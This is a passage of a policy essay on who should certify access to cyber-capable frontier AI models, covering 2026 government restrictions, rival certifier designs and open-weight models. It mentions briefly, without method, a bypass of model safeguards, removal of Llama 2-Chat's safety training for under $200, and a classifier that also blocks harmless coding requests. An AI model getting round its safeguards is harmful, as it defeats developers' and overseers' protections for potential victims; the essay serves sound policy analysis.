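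Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including China's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a former Facebook chief security officer who now works for the AI security company Corridor, reached a similar view after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research. Stamos said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action, and that if the administration wanted to beat China, this was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do", according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

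In the government's defense, officials could not be sure on June 12 how far the bypass went, and a trick that unlocks a minor task might also unlock a more harmful one. That could justify a short pause, but two weeks without Fable 5 is harder to justify if cheaper models could already do the same things.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. That day, at the administration's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says more mildly that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as the quickest route to a general release. It objected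 to making this a "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected to officials choosing customers company by company: "No law. No process. No oversight."

The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. OpenAI released Sol to the public on July 9, with the administration's approval.

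CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that future partner lists for restricted models would need government approval. A White House official replied that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases. The White House finalized its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) that the NSA has a key role in the program and wants access to all models. Anthropic and OpenAI now run their own access programs again, though Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the government.

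### An association, a seller and a government

| | Members' association | Developer | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Does the same work as the applicant | Knows the model and often holds the usage records | Has intelligence about attackers |
| Conflict of interest | Members judge their friends | Refusing a customer loses a sale | Politics, and possibly a stake in a developer |
| Consistency | Published pass and fail rules | Published requirements, private decisions | No published criteria for trusted partners |
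| Appeal | Usually another attempt | Back to the same company | No process in the June order |
| Carries over | Yes, between several associations | Apparently not | Could cover every developer in the country |

An association of penetration testers might judge a supervised exercise better than a developer's staff could. Anthropic already relies on some of this expertise when it accepts a testing accreditation as evidence. But an association could not see what its members did with the model afterwards, because the developer or the customer holds those records. A government might know that an applicant is under criminal investigation, which neither an association nor a developer would normally know.

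Rocketry associations have good reason to be strict, because their members stand near the launch pad and can lose their launch site after an accident. If penetration testers certified one another for AI access, most victims of a bad decision would be strangers, while every tester would benefit from an easy certificate.

A developer loses revenue when it refuses a customer, but an attack by a customer it approved could damage its reputation and bring lawsuits. It may also compete with the applicant. For example, Anthropic scans code for companies that might otherwise pay a security firm, and that firm may need Anthropic's approval to get a comparable model.

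Governments can have other interests even though they do not sell access. Quartz (2026) reported that when Sol went on general release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed continuing talks about a possible government stake in the company. Anthropic, meanwhile, was suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a national security risk after it raised concerns about the use of AI in war. This doesn't prove that officials favored OpenAI, and they restricted both companies, but outsiders can't rule out favoritism without published criteria.

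The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the June order for letting the NSA director both set the threshold and decide which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first, because these centers do not depend on developers for money. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners. Agencies would still make the final decision, and the extra assessment would take time.

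Biometric Update points out that secrecy keeps outsiders from knowing where the government sets the threshold for a powerful model or whether officials apply it consistently to all applicants. One reason to keep the tests secret is that a developer could train a model to do well on a published one. Tech Policy Press suggests a compromise based on export rules for computer chips, which use public measures such as processor speed. Officials could publish a rough capability threshold, so that developers know whether to expect a review, and classify the detailed tests.

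The criteria for trusted partners seem easier to publish. Anthropic lists the evidence it accepts from security firms, even though forgers can read the list. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported confusion about the government's program, although companies were eager to join.

A government certifier needs a better appeal process than a company does. If Anthropic wrongly withdrew the dental firm's access, the firm could ask it to reconsider. Anthropic would be reviewing its own decision, but the firm could also apply to OpenAI. It would not have that alternative if a government refusal covered every US developer. The June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Tech Policy Press contrasts it with drug and vehicle approvals, which combine published criteria, public comment and records that courts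 can eventually review.

### Whether approval should carry over

A flyer with a certificate from NAR, the Canadian association or the United Kingdom Rocketry Association can send Tripoli evidence of it and ask for the matching level. This works because all four associations certify people for the same classes of motor. Tripoli also has to accept differences in how the others test, such as NAR's online exam.

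Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to recognize each other's approvals, so the dental firm would have to apply twice. This wastes some effort but also limits the damage from a mistake. Suppose each company wrongly approves 10% of malicious applicants, and the two sets of mistakes are independent. If all of these applicants apply to both companies, 19% are approved by at least one, but only 1% get access to both companies' models. If each company accepted the other's approvals, all 19% would get access to both. Real mistakes probably overlap, since the same forged documents could fool both companies, which would make the difference smaller.

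The developers could share facts instead of decisions. An outside body could confirm once that the firm exists, employs the four testers and holds a valid accreditation, and each developer could decide what to allow. Sharing withdrawals would be more useful against attackers, who could otherwise move to another developer after a ban. But a mistaken withdrawal would then affect an honest firm's access to every developer's models, so the firm would need a chance to contest it before it is shared.

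### Three published designs

The main published proposals disagree about who should certify and about what the certifier should judge.

| Design | Who decides | Judges the model? | Judges the user? | Judges the use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* | The developer, using outside credentials | No | Yes | Only the topic of the answer |
| *Asymmetry by Design* | The developer | Yes | Yes | Partly, through the developer's goals |
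| *MAIAM* | An independent body | Yes, first | At the higher tiers | Partly, through its declared purpose |

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that developers sort sensitive answers into categories and require a credential for each. In an example from biology, anyone could get basic knowledge, but users would have to prove their identity to get protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, and would need a biosafety certificate to get information about viral surface proteins. If the model began an answer that the user wasn't cleared for, the system would refuse it, or perhaps log it for review if the category was unclear.

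The burden on ordinary users could be small. Wybitul estimates that a one-time identity check would cost under $2 and that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The design should make it harder for an anonymous attacker to split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions, provided the classifier detects the pieces.

Certification would do much less about a qualified person with a harmful purpose. The scientists in Anthropic's biology cases might well have held the right certificates. A certified tester at the dental firm could unlock exploit writing without showing who owns the target. Wybitul argues that the harm in a request depends on who is asking and why, but a credential mostly establishes who is asking.

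*Asymmetry by Design* proposes that the developer assess a model's cyber capabilities, then judge defenders by how securely they can use it and how much others depend on them. Low-risk capabilities would be widely available, medium-risk ones would go to selected defenders, and the most dangerous would be closed to nearly everyone. The developer would also set goals, such as repairing widely used open-source software, which would give it some say over how defenders use the model. Identity checks and monitoring would still have to catch a reputable defender who planned to misuse the model.

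The dental clinics would probably not qualify for a risky model, because the proposal gives small businesses as an example of defenders that developers might exclude. It also suggests that a government or developer could keep control of the model and use it to test other organizations' networks. The clinics would get a report without anyone having to trust them with the model, but the operator would still need to confirm that they owned the network.

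*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* starts by rating the model rather than the customer. An independent body scores the model from 1 to 3 on each of four criteria: its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its declared purpose and safety record. The highest score sets the tier. A coding tutor that scored 2, 3, 1 and 1 would be in Tier 3 because of its autonomy, even though its developer offered it for education.

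Tier 3 is for vetted organizations and purposes, which would be a drastic change from how companies sell their best models now. Good safeguards can widen access within a tier, but they can't move a model below the tier its capability requires. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so both would probably be in Tier 3, and members of the public would lose access to Fable unless they belonged to an approved organization. Defense Access and Red Team Access use the same models, so the tier can't distinguish between them, and someone would still have to decide which one each customer gets.

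### Small defenders and open-weight models

Any approval system favors organizations that already have the paperwork. An independent researcher can join Anthropic's defensive tier but not its Red Team tier, however good their work is. Requiring credentials can also exclude people in countries where some certificates are not available. Wybitul suggests manual approval for researchers in that position. Under the June order, officials are to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including powerful models where appropriate. Access alone may not be enough, because many small organizations have nobody with the time or training to use these tools.

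Attackers may not need approval, because anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and change it. The developer cannot monitor them or withdraw the copy. *MAIAM* cites research in which people removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older open-weight model, for under $200. Once such a model can do the same work as a restricted one, the restriction mostly affects people who follow the rules.

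Rival developers can catch up quickly. On July 17, 38 days after Fable 5's release, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC reported had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, responded that the United States would lose the AI race if it got bogged down in rules that other countries ignored. A model that catches up in general performance may still be worse at finding software flaws, but a certifier can't count on rivals taking long to catch up.

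Supporters of restricted access can reply that even a short lead gives defenders such as Glasswing's partners time to find and repair flaws. If a supplier repairs a flaw before attackers have a comparable model, the attackers can no longer use that flaw against customers who install the patch. *MAIAM* argues that restrictions can make the spread of dangerous models more expensive and less frequent, even though some models will leak and some developers will publish theirs anyway.

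How much a delay helps depends on how quickly people write and install fixes. If a supplier takes three months to write a fix and its customers take another three to install it, a six-month delay is just long enough and a 38-day delay is far too short. Early access helps most with widely used software, because one supplier's fix can protect thousands of small businesses that never use the model. It does little for a badly configured server at one dental clinic, because nobody with early access is likely to examine it.

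*Asymmetry by Design* suggests that developers widen access once open-weight models match theirs, so that defenders are not left with weaker tools than attackers. A certifier would therefore have to keep testing open-weight models as well as vetting applicants, and relax a tier's requirements when those models caught up.
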